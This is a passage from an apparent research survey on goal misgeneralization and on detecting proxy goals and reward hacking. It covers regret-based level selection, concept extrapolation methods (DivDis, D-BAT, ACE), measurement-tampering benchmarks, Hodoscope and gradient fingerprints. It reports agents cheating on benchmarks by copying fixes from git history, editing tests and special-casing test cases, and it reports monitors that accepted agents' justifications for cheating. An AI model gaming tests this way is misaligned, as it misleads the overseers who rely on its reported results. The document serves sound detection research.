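The main advantage is being able to make new examples. Just Train Twice can only give more weight to the conflict cases it already has, and a large network can memorise those. An agent trained repeatedly on the same 16 mazes could probably memorise them too. Altered copies make this harder because a route that works in one maze fails in the next.

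Selecting by regret also removes examples on which even the best model would score badly, while an error set keeps them. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to mislabelled photographs, but a maze with no solution drops out of the buffer, at least when regret is estimated well.

The adversary also keeps revising its choice of levels as the agent changes. Frequent revision lowered accuracy for Just Train Twice, but it can be less harmful here. If the agent stops pursuing the proxy, the conflict cases lose their regret and the adversary chooses other levels. Their regret rises again if the agent goes back to the proxy, which gives the adversary reason to choose them again.

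However, the buffer is no better than an error set for finding out what went wrong. It also holds levels that are just difficult for the agent. This hardly matters for training, since the agent should practice those more too, but anyone who wants to know what the proxy goal was would have to work it out from the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could count the conflict cases in the buffer only because they had designed the proxy themselves. Their method can correct an unforeseen goal without anyone learning what it was.

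### Whether the adversary can reach the conflict cases

Level replay can only select from levels it has drawn, so it cannot find conflict cases when α is 0. Level editing also failed at α = 0 in the main experiments, because the researchers allowed only edits that never turn an ordinary level into a conflict case. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere in the maze, the buffer filled with conflict cases even at α = 0, with either estimate of regret. This is a real advance over using an error set, which cannot help when the correlation is complete.

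It is less clear how much the adversary contributed. In Keys and Chests, the unrestricted edit made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability, so its designer had already thought of the variation that matters. Moving objects at random is more neutral, and in a small maze it soon produces a conflict case. In a richer environment, the designer must still decide what can vary, and an unforeseen proxy may depend on something the designer kept fixed.

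Conflict cases also need to be varied enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. Plausibly, "go to that part of the maze and then look for cheese" works almost as well as the intended goal in such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test in which the conflict cases had the cheese only near the corner. Some of their adversarial runs still learned to find it anywhere, while ordinary training did badly for every size of region. But when they mapped where trained agents succeeded, they found that agents trained with some methods still missed the cheese in particular positions.

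Larger worlds make the search harder. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues studied mazes with a key and a locked door in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). Only a small fraction of random mazes require the key, because the agent can usually walk around the door. As the mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 21 × 21, methods that rely on random levels fell well behind a trained generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it. Training with the generator took about four times as long. These experiments tested skill, but an adversary that looks for conflict cases has the same difficulty, because the useful levels become a smaller part of a larger space.

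For more realistic settings, they suggest using a world model, a network that has learned to simulate an environment, as the generator. Language models can also generate situations. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that write code for new environments or invent tasks from what is on a computer's screen. One system keeps tasks that are novel and that the agent can learn from, but searching for situations where two goals conflict would need a different criterion.

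Even a good supply of conflict cases may come too late to correct a proxy goal. In Brown and Young's two-stage mazes, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less when both goals shared a feature such as colour. A proxy learned early in training might make the intended goal harder to learn in the same way. The minimax guarantee applies to the policy that training ends with, and doesn't ensure that training will reach a policy that qualifies if the conflict cases arrive late.

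### Whether it can recognise them

An adversary that finds a conflict case must also detect that the agent could have done better. The practical estimate of regret fails if the mouse has never reached the cheese in that maze. The mouse's highest reward so far is 0, so its estimated regret is 0, just as in a maze with no solution.

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent and measuring how much more reward it earns than the first. But if both agents have learned to run to the corner, the gap between them is also 0. Training a second agent also takes a lot of computation, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on a fixed budget, estimating regret more accurately means the adversary can check fewer situations.

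*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used estimates of regret on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. The estimates tended to follow how often the agent succeeded, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. The theory therefore seems sound, and the problem seems to be in the estimates.

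Their alternative is to choose levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. This improves training for skill, but it could be a poor way to find a wrong goal. If the mouse runs past the cheese every time, p is 0 and the level scores 0. The improved regret estimate of Mead and colleagues also scores any level that the agent has never solved as 0. Both rules exclude impossible levels, but they would also exclude the conflict cases where the agent follows the proxy most consistently. In a small maze, a mouse will sometimes reach the cheese by accident and reveal that the level has a solution, but a highly competent system might make fewer such mistakes.

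Some regret is also impossible to remove. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that cannot see the cheese will go the wrong way in at least one of them, while a policy made for that maze would not. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, and the guarantee weakens when it doesn't. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that the adversary may then keep choosing situations where the agent cannot improve, so learning stalls elsewhere. Under the paper's refined objective, the agent keeps improving in the remaining situations. Language models often face requests that different users would want answered differently, so this problem could be common outside mazes.

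High regret does not always mean harm, either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a result with the best possible one cannot show whether it is harmful or merely suboptimal. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. In one situation, an agent gains 60 when it could have gained 100, so its regret is 40. In another, it loses 20 when it could have gained 10, so its regret is 30. The adversary would choose the first situation because its regret is higher, although only the second is harmful. This matters little if training brings regret close to 0 everywhere, but it matters more if training leaves regret well above 0.

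All the direct evidence that the method corrects goals comes from small mazes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many known examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. A model that can explain the intended goal may still pursue a different one, and Theorem 1 applies to complex policies as well as simple ones. But the objection is a good reason not to expect the thresholds of 1% and 10% to hold for language models.

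Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI does, because more capable systems should make more capable adversaries. A more capable adversary would plausibly be better at generating situations, and a stronger second agent could help to estimate the obtainable reward more accurately. The second agent would help less if it came from the same kind of training and had learned the same proxy.

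## The view that training data cannot settle the goal, so several readings must be kept

Searching for situations with high regret requires a correct reward for those situations. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who founded the Oxford company Aligned AI, start from the case where nobody has one. When the shortcut and the intended goal always coincide in training, as in CoinRun, there are no errors to learn from. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the shortcut's link with the correct answer never varies, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

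Armstrong, Gorman, Oliver Daniels and others therefore want a system to form several hypotheses that all fit its training data, then look for new inputs on which those hypotheses differ. These inputs need no labels or rewards until someone has to choose between the hypotheses.

### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes concept extrapolation as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal from the context in which it was defined to other contexts. This ability is needed when features that always occurred together stop doing so, which Armstrong calls *model splintering*.

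Armstrong explained the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Suppose developers train an AI on videos, with a high reward for those of happy people and a low reward for those of sad people. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit this data. A powerful AI that adopted the second goal might fill the universe with such videos.

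Armstrong accepted that the video goal fits the data best, since the rewards were attached to videos. But an AI with a good model of the world would also know that the videos show real people, whose happiness involves certain reactions and hormones. A goal about those people would fit the data far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the developers ruled out the video goal, the next candidate might then be close to what they wanted. Armstrong called this a strong but unproven belief. It matters because keeping several hypotheses only helps if the intended one is among them.

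An AI that cannot yet tell which goal is right could pursue a mixture. If it maximises the average of the two rewards, R₁ and R₂, it may still neglect the humans whenever videos are easier to make. Armstrong has also suggested maximising log R₁ + log R₂, which falls without limit as either reward approaches zero, so the AI would have to make some humans happy as well as making videos.

### DivDis and D-BAT

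Two methods from 2022 apply the idea to classifiers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could be recognising the animal or the background, and the label of one photograph of a cow in the desert would settle which.

Their method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. It minimises

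(loss of each head on labelled data) + λ₁ × (mutual information between the heads' answers on new inputs) + λ₂ × (penalty for lopsided answers)

Mutual information is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to every new input. Lee and colleagues did not reward disagreement directly, because one head could then reverse the other's answer on every new photograph, and the two would always disagree while using the same feature.

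D-BAT, introduced by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does reward disagreement directly. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then a second that must fit the same labels but contradict the first on the new inputs. If the models give "cow" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

which is zero only when they are certain of opposite answers.

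Both methods can work even when the proxy matches the label in every training example. Lee and colleagues removed every conflict case from the labelled Waterbirds data and used the standard validation images as unlabelled new inputs. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on handwritten digits whose colour always matched their shape, then tested on randomly coloured digits. Accuracy was 12.3% after ordinary training and 90.2% with D-BAT.

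### How ACE works

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a third method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Aligned AI partly funded the work and has a patent pending on the method, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

ACE makes the heads disagree only on the new inputs where they already differ most. Suppose all the labelled photographs show birds on matching backgrounds, and there are 1,000 new, unlabelled photographs. With two heads, training goes as follows:

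1. Both heads learn the labelled photographs with the ordinary loss. They fit these equally well but differ slightly on the new ones.
2. For each new photograph, the program calculates how likely the heads are to disagree in each direction. If head 1 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.7 and head 2 gives it 0.4, the probability of "waterbird" from head 1 and "landbird" from head 2 is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
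3. The program picks the k photographs with the highest probability in each direction. The number k comes from an assumed lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of new inputs on which the two concepts call for different answers. With a bound of 10%, k is 50 in each direction.
4. Training treats these disagreements as if they were correct labels. On the first 50 photographs, it pushes head 1 towards "waterbird" and head 2 towards "landbird". On the other 50 it does the opposite.
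5. The program repeats the ranking as the heads change, and gradually raises the bound from zero to its full value.

The first 50 photographs add this term to the loss, where λ sets its weight:

(λ/k) × Σ [−log p₁(waterbird) − log p₂(landbird)]

The other 50 add the same term with the labels swapped. The remaining 900 add no term, so the heads can agree on them without penalty. When one kind of conflict case is much more common than the other, the program can instead pick the most likely disagreements regardless of direction.

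This procedure magnifies small initial differences between the heads, which could grow into two arbitrary rules instead of "bird" and "background". Daniels and colleagues argue that training the heads to be confident pushes the boundary between each head's answers into regions with few examples. If photographs of waterbirds in forests form their own cluster, each head will tend to give the whole cluster the same answer. The argument depends on human concepts following such clusters.

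### How often the hypotheses should disagree

The three methods differ most in the rate of disagreement they assume. Suppose bird and background conflict in 100 of the 1,000 new photographs:

| Method | Assumed rate of disagreement | Effect on the correct pair of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | The rate for unrelated concepts (50% if all answers are equally common) | Penalised for disagreeing too rarely |
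| D-BAT | 100% | Penalised for agreeing on 900 photographs |
| ACE, bound of 10% | At least 10% | No penalty |
| ACE, bound of 50% | At least 50% | Penalised for disagreeing too rarely |

The disagreement rate that DivDis assumes depends on how common each answer is. If 90% of the new photographs showed landbirds and 90% showed land, and bird type and background were unrelated, the two would disagree on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the photographs.

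Daniels and colleagues proved that, with two heads, the correct pair of concepts minimizes the ACE loss as long as each kind of conflict is at least as common as its lower bound. For DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair minimizes the loss only at one exact rate of conflict. But other pairs may also minimize the ACE loss, so the proof does not show that ACE will find the correct one. The researchers point out that the correct pair minimizes even the ordinary training loss.

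*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) independently tested the two older methods, D-BAT and DivDis, on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the digit and vehicle conflicted in every new image, while DivDis did best when they conflicted in half of them. At other rates of conflict, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

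Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six completely correlated datasets, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. D-BAT's typical score was low at every rate, probably because it relies on one feature being simpler than the other, which was not true of every dataset.

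ACE therefore requires less of the data than the other two, but someone has to set the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and choosing the highest that does not noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a weaker one on realistic photographs. They call their cut-off ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the true mix rates.

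### Results on Waterbirds

ACE was designed for complete correlations, but its most detailed published scores are for the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes some conflict cases. Those scores therefore measure its performance when the correlation is incomplete.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy for birds | Average accuracy for backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 63.1% ± 2.9 |
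| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 74.0% ± 3.6 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 72.9% ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 90.7% ± 1.1 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is about three points, well within the variation between DivDis runs, but its lead on backgrounds is much clearer. One head learned to recognise backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy without any background labels, a kind of discovery that could expose an unforeseen shortcut.

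Methods based on errors can do better on birds when the training data contains conflict cases. Garg and colleagues reported 88.0% with such data. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% for DivDis on the same task when they tuned it without group labels, 13 points more than DivDis scored in the comparison with ACE.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem closer to supervising advanced AI. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something good has happened, but someone may have interfered with them.

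In one dataset, each example is a short computer program about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" take actions, and then three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code has rewritten the vault's functions so that the shine and list checks also pass. The task is to tell these *fake positives* from *real positives*, where the diamond is still there.

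In the *trusted* part of the data, the measurements are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate a diamond" always agree. In the *untrusted* part, they sometimes differ, and nobody knows when. Daniels and colleagues gave ACE the labels for the trusted part and the programs from the untrusted part without their measurements.

If the diamond is there, the measurements almost always show it, so the two hypotheses should disagree only when the measurements show a diamond that isn't there. Daniels and colleagues built this asymmetry into the loss, and it also determined which head to use. When the heads disagree, the one that predicts "no diamond" should be tracking the diamond.

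The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 50%. The best method scored 98.5% on the diamond dataset, and ACE came within one percentage point. On a second dataset, of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditor, the best method scored 96.1%, while ACE scored lower but still beat DivDis and was well above two simple baselines.

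The best method learns from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, such as a theft that fooled only two of the three checks. ACE does not need these signs of failed tampering, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could be useful against an AI skilled enough never to leave any.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy in some ways. Roger and colleagues built the tampering into fixed datasets instead of training an AI to tamper. The language models were small, with 350 million and one billion parameters. Daniels and colleagues also gave ACE a lower bound that matched the actual rate of fake positives among the untrusted examples, about 10%, which developers would not normally know.

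### The CoinRun experiment of 2023

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had already applied an earlier version of ACE to the coin agent. They trained the agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then had it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward. From the recorded images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

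The researchers could show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which was right. The person selected the coin with this one answer. The agent then trained in the new levels using ACE's estimate of the reward. The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.5% |
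| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

Even the random agent scored over half, because many coins lie on the way to the right. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. The ACE agent's goal had clearly changed, though it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without results for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, it is hard to say how many of those misses came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill.

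The paper's title presented the method as a solution to goal misgeneralisation, while its conclusion suggested that the method could scale to a full solution. The evidence came from a single game with two hypotheses, and the algorithm was proprietary at the time. The 2025 paper makes more cautious claims and describes the method in full, but it tests classifiers, not game-playing agents.

### Whether suitable new inputs are available

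ACE cannot separate two concepts unless some of the new inputs bring them into conflict. In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers had already created this conflict by moving the coin. Developers would not know what to vary for an unforeseen proxy goal, and they would have the same difficulty with an adversary.

But ACE's new inputs need no labels, so developers could collect them in large numbers from ordinary use. They also don't have to match the final task exactly. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on digits joined to pictures of cars and trucks. Ordinary training scored 50.0% on the test. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the new inputs were unlabelled test images, but only 58.0% when they showed digits joined to pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats.

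Armstrong replies that a system should eventually need far fewer examples. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which a system works out the right objective the first time it meets an unfamiliar situation. Armstrong said there had been good progress with half of the 50 CoinRun levels. The 2025 version still learns from a whole set of new inputs, so a conflict that first appears in deployment would come too late for it, unless the system could stop or act cautiously in the meantime.

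### Whether the heads learn the right concepts

Two heads can fit the training labels and still disagree about something irrelevant, which Daniels and colleagues list as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. For instance, if the new photographs were darker than the old ones, a head could learn to answer differently on dark photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly warn that badly chosen new inputs can introduce another shortcut.

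Benoit and colleagues proved that disagreement alone guarantees very little. With four new images and two possible answers, there are seven hypotheses that each differ from every other on at least two images, yet none gets more than two images right. In general, for n new inputs, there can be 2n − 1 such hypotheses, all no better than guessing. Success therefore depends on which rules the network learns most readily. In their experiments, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

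Daniels and colleagues propose making the network represent old and new inputs more similarly, so that the heads can't use differences between the two sets. This seems sensible for a change in lighting, but it could be harder when the new inputs differ because they contain the conflict cases.

### How many hypotheses to keep

Developers also fix the number of heads in advance, and all of ACE's published experiments use two. If three concepts diverge in the new inputs, two heads cannot represent them all. Adding heads makes the method more complicated, because the basic version of ACE needs a lower bound for each way the heads can disagree. F heads with yes-or-no answers can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways, which is 2 for two heads, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten.

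Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two hypotheses with DivDis or D-BAT, and DivDis performed worse as the number rose towards 64. This is a serious problem for finding unforeseen goals, because people can't select a hypothesis that the system never formed.

Armstrong replied to this kind of concern in the AXRP interview. If the training images each show two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features. In Armstrong's view, the unlabelled data indicates which of them matter. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if the unlabelled images combine a zero with a one, and between left and right if they combine halves of digits. This is a good reason not to list every possible feature, but developers still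 can't tell from it how many heads they need for the distinctions that do appear.

### Choosing among the hypotheses

Someone must then choose the intended hypothesis. Lee and colleagues rank the new inputs by how strongly the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. They normally use 16 labels, though one was enough for images that joined digits to cars and trucks. On completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a model.

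Disagreement between heads is a better guide to which labels to request than the uncertainty of a single model. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a shortcut is often confident where it is wrong, so requesting labels only for uncertain cases will miss those errors. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot similarly detects which features its training has left ambiguous and asks people about them. But it chooses from a list of candidate features supplied beforehand, so this would not reveal a feature missing from the list.

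A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling any new data. Lee and colleagues used a technique that highlights which parts of an image influence each head. One head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task's purpose could pick the right one.

Most of the scores for these methods leave this step out. Benoit and colleagues assumed a judge who always picked the best hypothesis, and Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match ACE's heads to concepts in their image and text experiments. The scores therefore measure how good the available hypotheses were, not how reliably people would choose between them.

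Armstrong and colleagues expect that the agent will eventually make the choice itself, but they left this to later work. Until then, a person has to give the right answer in the cases where the hypotheses differ. That is easy for a cow in the desert or a picture of a coin, but much harder for a vault whose measurements all indicate a diamond, because the person would need some other way to check whether the diamond is there.

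## The view that automatic grouping should bring candidates to human judges

ACE needs a person only after it has formed a few hypotheses. Other researchers give people a larger role, arguing that software can sort a large body of behaviour and identify what is distinctive about some of it, but cannot tell whether the distinctive part is wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background is faulty if its task is to name birds but correct if its task is to name landscapes, and its internal representations don't show which task the designers intended.

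Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, give an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known faults in real software. The software comes with a history of its other versions, which the command "git log" lists. In an outdated set-up of the test, this history included the finished repairs, so an agent could look one up and copy it. The researchers showed a "git log" command to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether it was suspicious. The model described the command as "a routine investigation step", but flagged it immediately when they told the model about the exploit.

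This is a single example, and honest programmers use the same command every day. A human reviewer who saw nothing else might have called it routine too. Zhong and colleagues claim only that language models can't be counted on to catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to them, not that they will always be unreliable judges. They give a second reason for caution in *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which reports that language models monitoring an agent often accepted its sophisticated justifications for cheating.

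Comparison seems to help language models as well as people. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 coding sessions, just over half of which contained reward hacking. A language model wrote the sessions and software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. The models had more trouble with hacks that depended on what the code meant than with those visible in its form, while people did well on both.

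### Comparing what agents do

Hodoscope helps people find unusual behaviour in records of agents at work. The reviewer first sorts the records into groups, for example by which model produced them. Hodoscope then splits each record into single actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, and leaves out the names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different projects should therefore get nearly the same summary.

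A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a standard technique flattens these lists into a two-dimensional map on which similar actions lie close together. For each group g, the program estimates how densely the group's actions fill the area around each point p. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of f_g′(p) over the other groups g′)

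Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point and K is the number of groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the program colours the area red on that model's map. For the second model it is 0.02 − 0.17 = −0.15, so the area is blue on its map. The reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the actions.

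The program can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action where the density difference is largest, then keeps choosing the action with the highest product of rescaled density difference and distance to the nearest action already chosen. Multiplying by distance stops the reviewer from reading the same behaviour repeatedly.

The language model in this process only has to summarise similar actions in similar words, which is much easier than recognising cheating. Even when the researchers replaced their models with weaker ones from 2024, the reviewer would have reached the first instance of cheating within about four actions.

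### The flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark that strips most of the code from a software library and has an agent rewrite it. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions in which the agent browsed the library's history. The researchers read a few of these actions and saw that the agent was finding the original code and copying it back.

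Nobody had reported this flaw before. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair, which was to give agents a copy of the library without its history. The evaluators then ran five of the models again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
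| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The repair removed the shortcut and left the task unchanged, so the fall in MiniMax-M2.5's score is good evidence that the model had depended on copying. The model's running time almost quadrupled, which fits this explanation.

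The evidence about the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably has 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from solving eight tasks to solving three, while each of the others would have lost two. Chance differences between runs could explain part of such a small loss. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the repair, although an agent that can no longer copy should need more time.

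Still, this is one of the clearest cases in which a method without labels led people to a shortcut they had not foreseen, even though the benchmark had counted every copied solution as a success.

### How much reading it saves

In two further tests, the researchers looked for cheating that others had already documented. For the SWE-bench exploit, they compared a model called iQuest-Coder with four others. For ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5 on the impossible tasks and on the original, solvable ones. Several kinds of cheating showed up as separate clusters, including edits to the tests and code written to treat one test case specially.

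To measure how much effort this saved, they wrote strict rules for identifying clear cheating, then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first instance.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that match the rule | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read, Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions read, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
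| Actions read, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Reading in Hodoscope's order is therefore about 6 to 23 times faster than reading at random. On Commit0, it reduces the reading by only five actions, because cheating was so common there that anyone reading at random would soon have found it.

The third row gives less support to the idea of distinctiveness. It shows results for a version of the program that favours dense areas of a group's own map and ignores the other groups. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, that version did about as well as the one that compares groups. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest.

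These counts also hold only if the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order contained 1.2 clear instances on average, so a reviewer who missed one might not see another for some time. The only reviewers so far have been the researchers, who study reward hacking. They made each discovery in less than ten minutes, after reviewing at most 12 actions.

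### The reviewer supplies the groups

Hodoscope reverses the problem that the classifier methods address. The reviewer can supply the groups without extra work because developers know which model produced each action, so only the behaviour that sets a group apart is unknown.

This works when the groups differ in the behaviour that matters. If all 15 models had copied code from the history equally often, the density differences would have been close to zero. A proxy goal that every model picks up from similar training data would be just as hard to see. Choosing the groups can also require suspecting what is wrong. On ImpossibleBench, the researchers knew that any success on the impossible tasks required cheating, so they knew which comparison would be useful. With an unforeseen goal, a reviewer would have to try many comparisons.

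Automatic grouping can also miss rare behaviour, because one agent misbehaving once doesn't form a cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The second matters especially for goal misgeneralization, which may appear only in rare situations.

Hodoscope also examines actions one at a time, but a goal often shows only in a sequence of actions. The CoinRun agent runs and jumps in much the same way whether it is trying to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. A map of its single actions might show little difference between the two goals, but a map of whole levels would separate those where it took the coin from those where it ran past.

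### Sorting responses by their gradients

An agent that copies code leaves a visible record, but a language model can also exploit a flaw while writing reasoning that looks sound. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such exploits from the model's internal computation.

In one task, small language models learned through reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems in which the researchers had hidden the correct answer, disguised as an identification number. In one example, the model wrote plausible reasoning that ended in the hidden answer, 6, but without the hint it answered 5.

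Their method, Gradient Fingerprint, starts from the loss for a response y to a prompt x:

L(y | x) = −Σ log p(next word of y | x and the words of y so far)

The gradient of this loss shows how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that response more likely. The researchers expected honest and dishonest solutions to require different changes, even when they read alike. A full gradient has too many numbers to compare, so they compute it only for small add-on components in the five layers that change the model's representations most. They then compress the result to a list of 1,024 numbers and scale it to a standard length to get the response's fingerprint.

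A clustering program divides the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group consists mainly of reward hacking. Every response then gets a score

S = exp(−d₋) / [exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)]

where d₋ is its squared distance from the centre of the hacking group and d₊ its squared distance from the centre of the other group. A response halfway between the centres scores 0.5, and one closer to the hacking group scores more.

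### How well the fingerprints work

To determine which responses were reward hacking in mathematics and code, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted the original response as honest if the model's answer was still right, and as reward hacking if it became wrong. The third task was multiple-choice logic puzzles without hints, where a model could earn the reward by guessing. For these, GPT-5 judged whether the written reasoning supported the answer.

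They compared their method with CoT-Monitor and TRACE. CoT-Monitor uses a language model to flag responses that look like cheating. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points to check how early the model can give an answer that earns the reward. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant responses a method finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

| Task | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
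|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Code | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Mathematics, early in training | 76–77% | Up to 53% | Up to 43% |

The lead on code and mathematics is impressive because the hint test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the response. The result on logic puzzles is harder to interpret because GPT-5 supplied the ground truth by reading the responses, and CoT-Monitor used a weaker model to do a similar job. Part of CoT-Monitor's low score may therefore reflect the difference between the two models.

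Gradients also did better than clustering the model's internal representations, an approach that had worked for image classifiers. Early in training on mathematics, the representation clusters scored 65%, compared with 77% for the gradient fingerprints.

Wang and colleagues then used the scores to choose honest responses for further training. Before this training, the model could solve 30.5% of mathematics problems without relying on the hint, and the training raised that share to 37.1%. Training on randomly chosen responses raised it to 32.0%, and a model that had never seen any hints reached 48.4%.

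The method failed when most responses were reward hacking. After 20 training steps on mathematics, 92% of responses were hacks, and the F1 score fell to 16%. The clustering program tends to make groups of similar size, so it split the hacks between them, and they made up more than half of even the supposedly honest group. The researchers consider this failure less important in practice, because the aim is to catch the problem early. A reviewer might not need clusters at that stage anyway, because a random sample of 16 responses would contain about 15 hacks.

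Fixing the number of groups at two causes another problem. On the logic puzzles, the fingerprints formed two clusters early in training but three later, and accuracy declined. Developers have the same problem when they choose the number of heads in ACE.

### What the reviewer of 32 responses can tell

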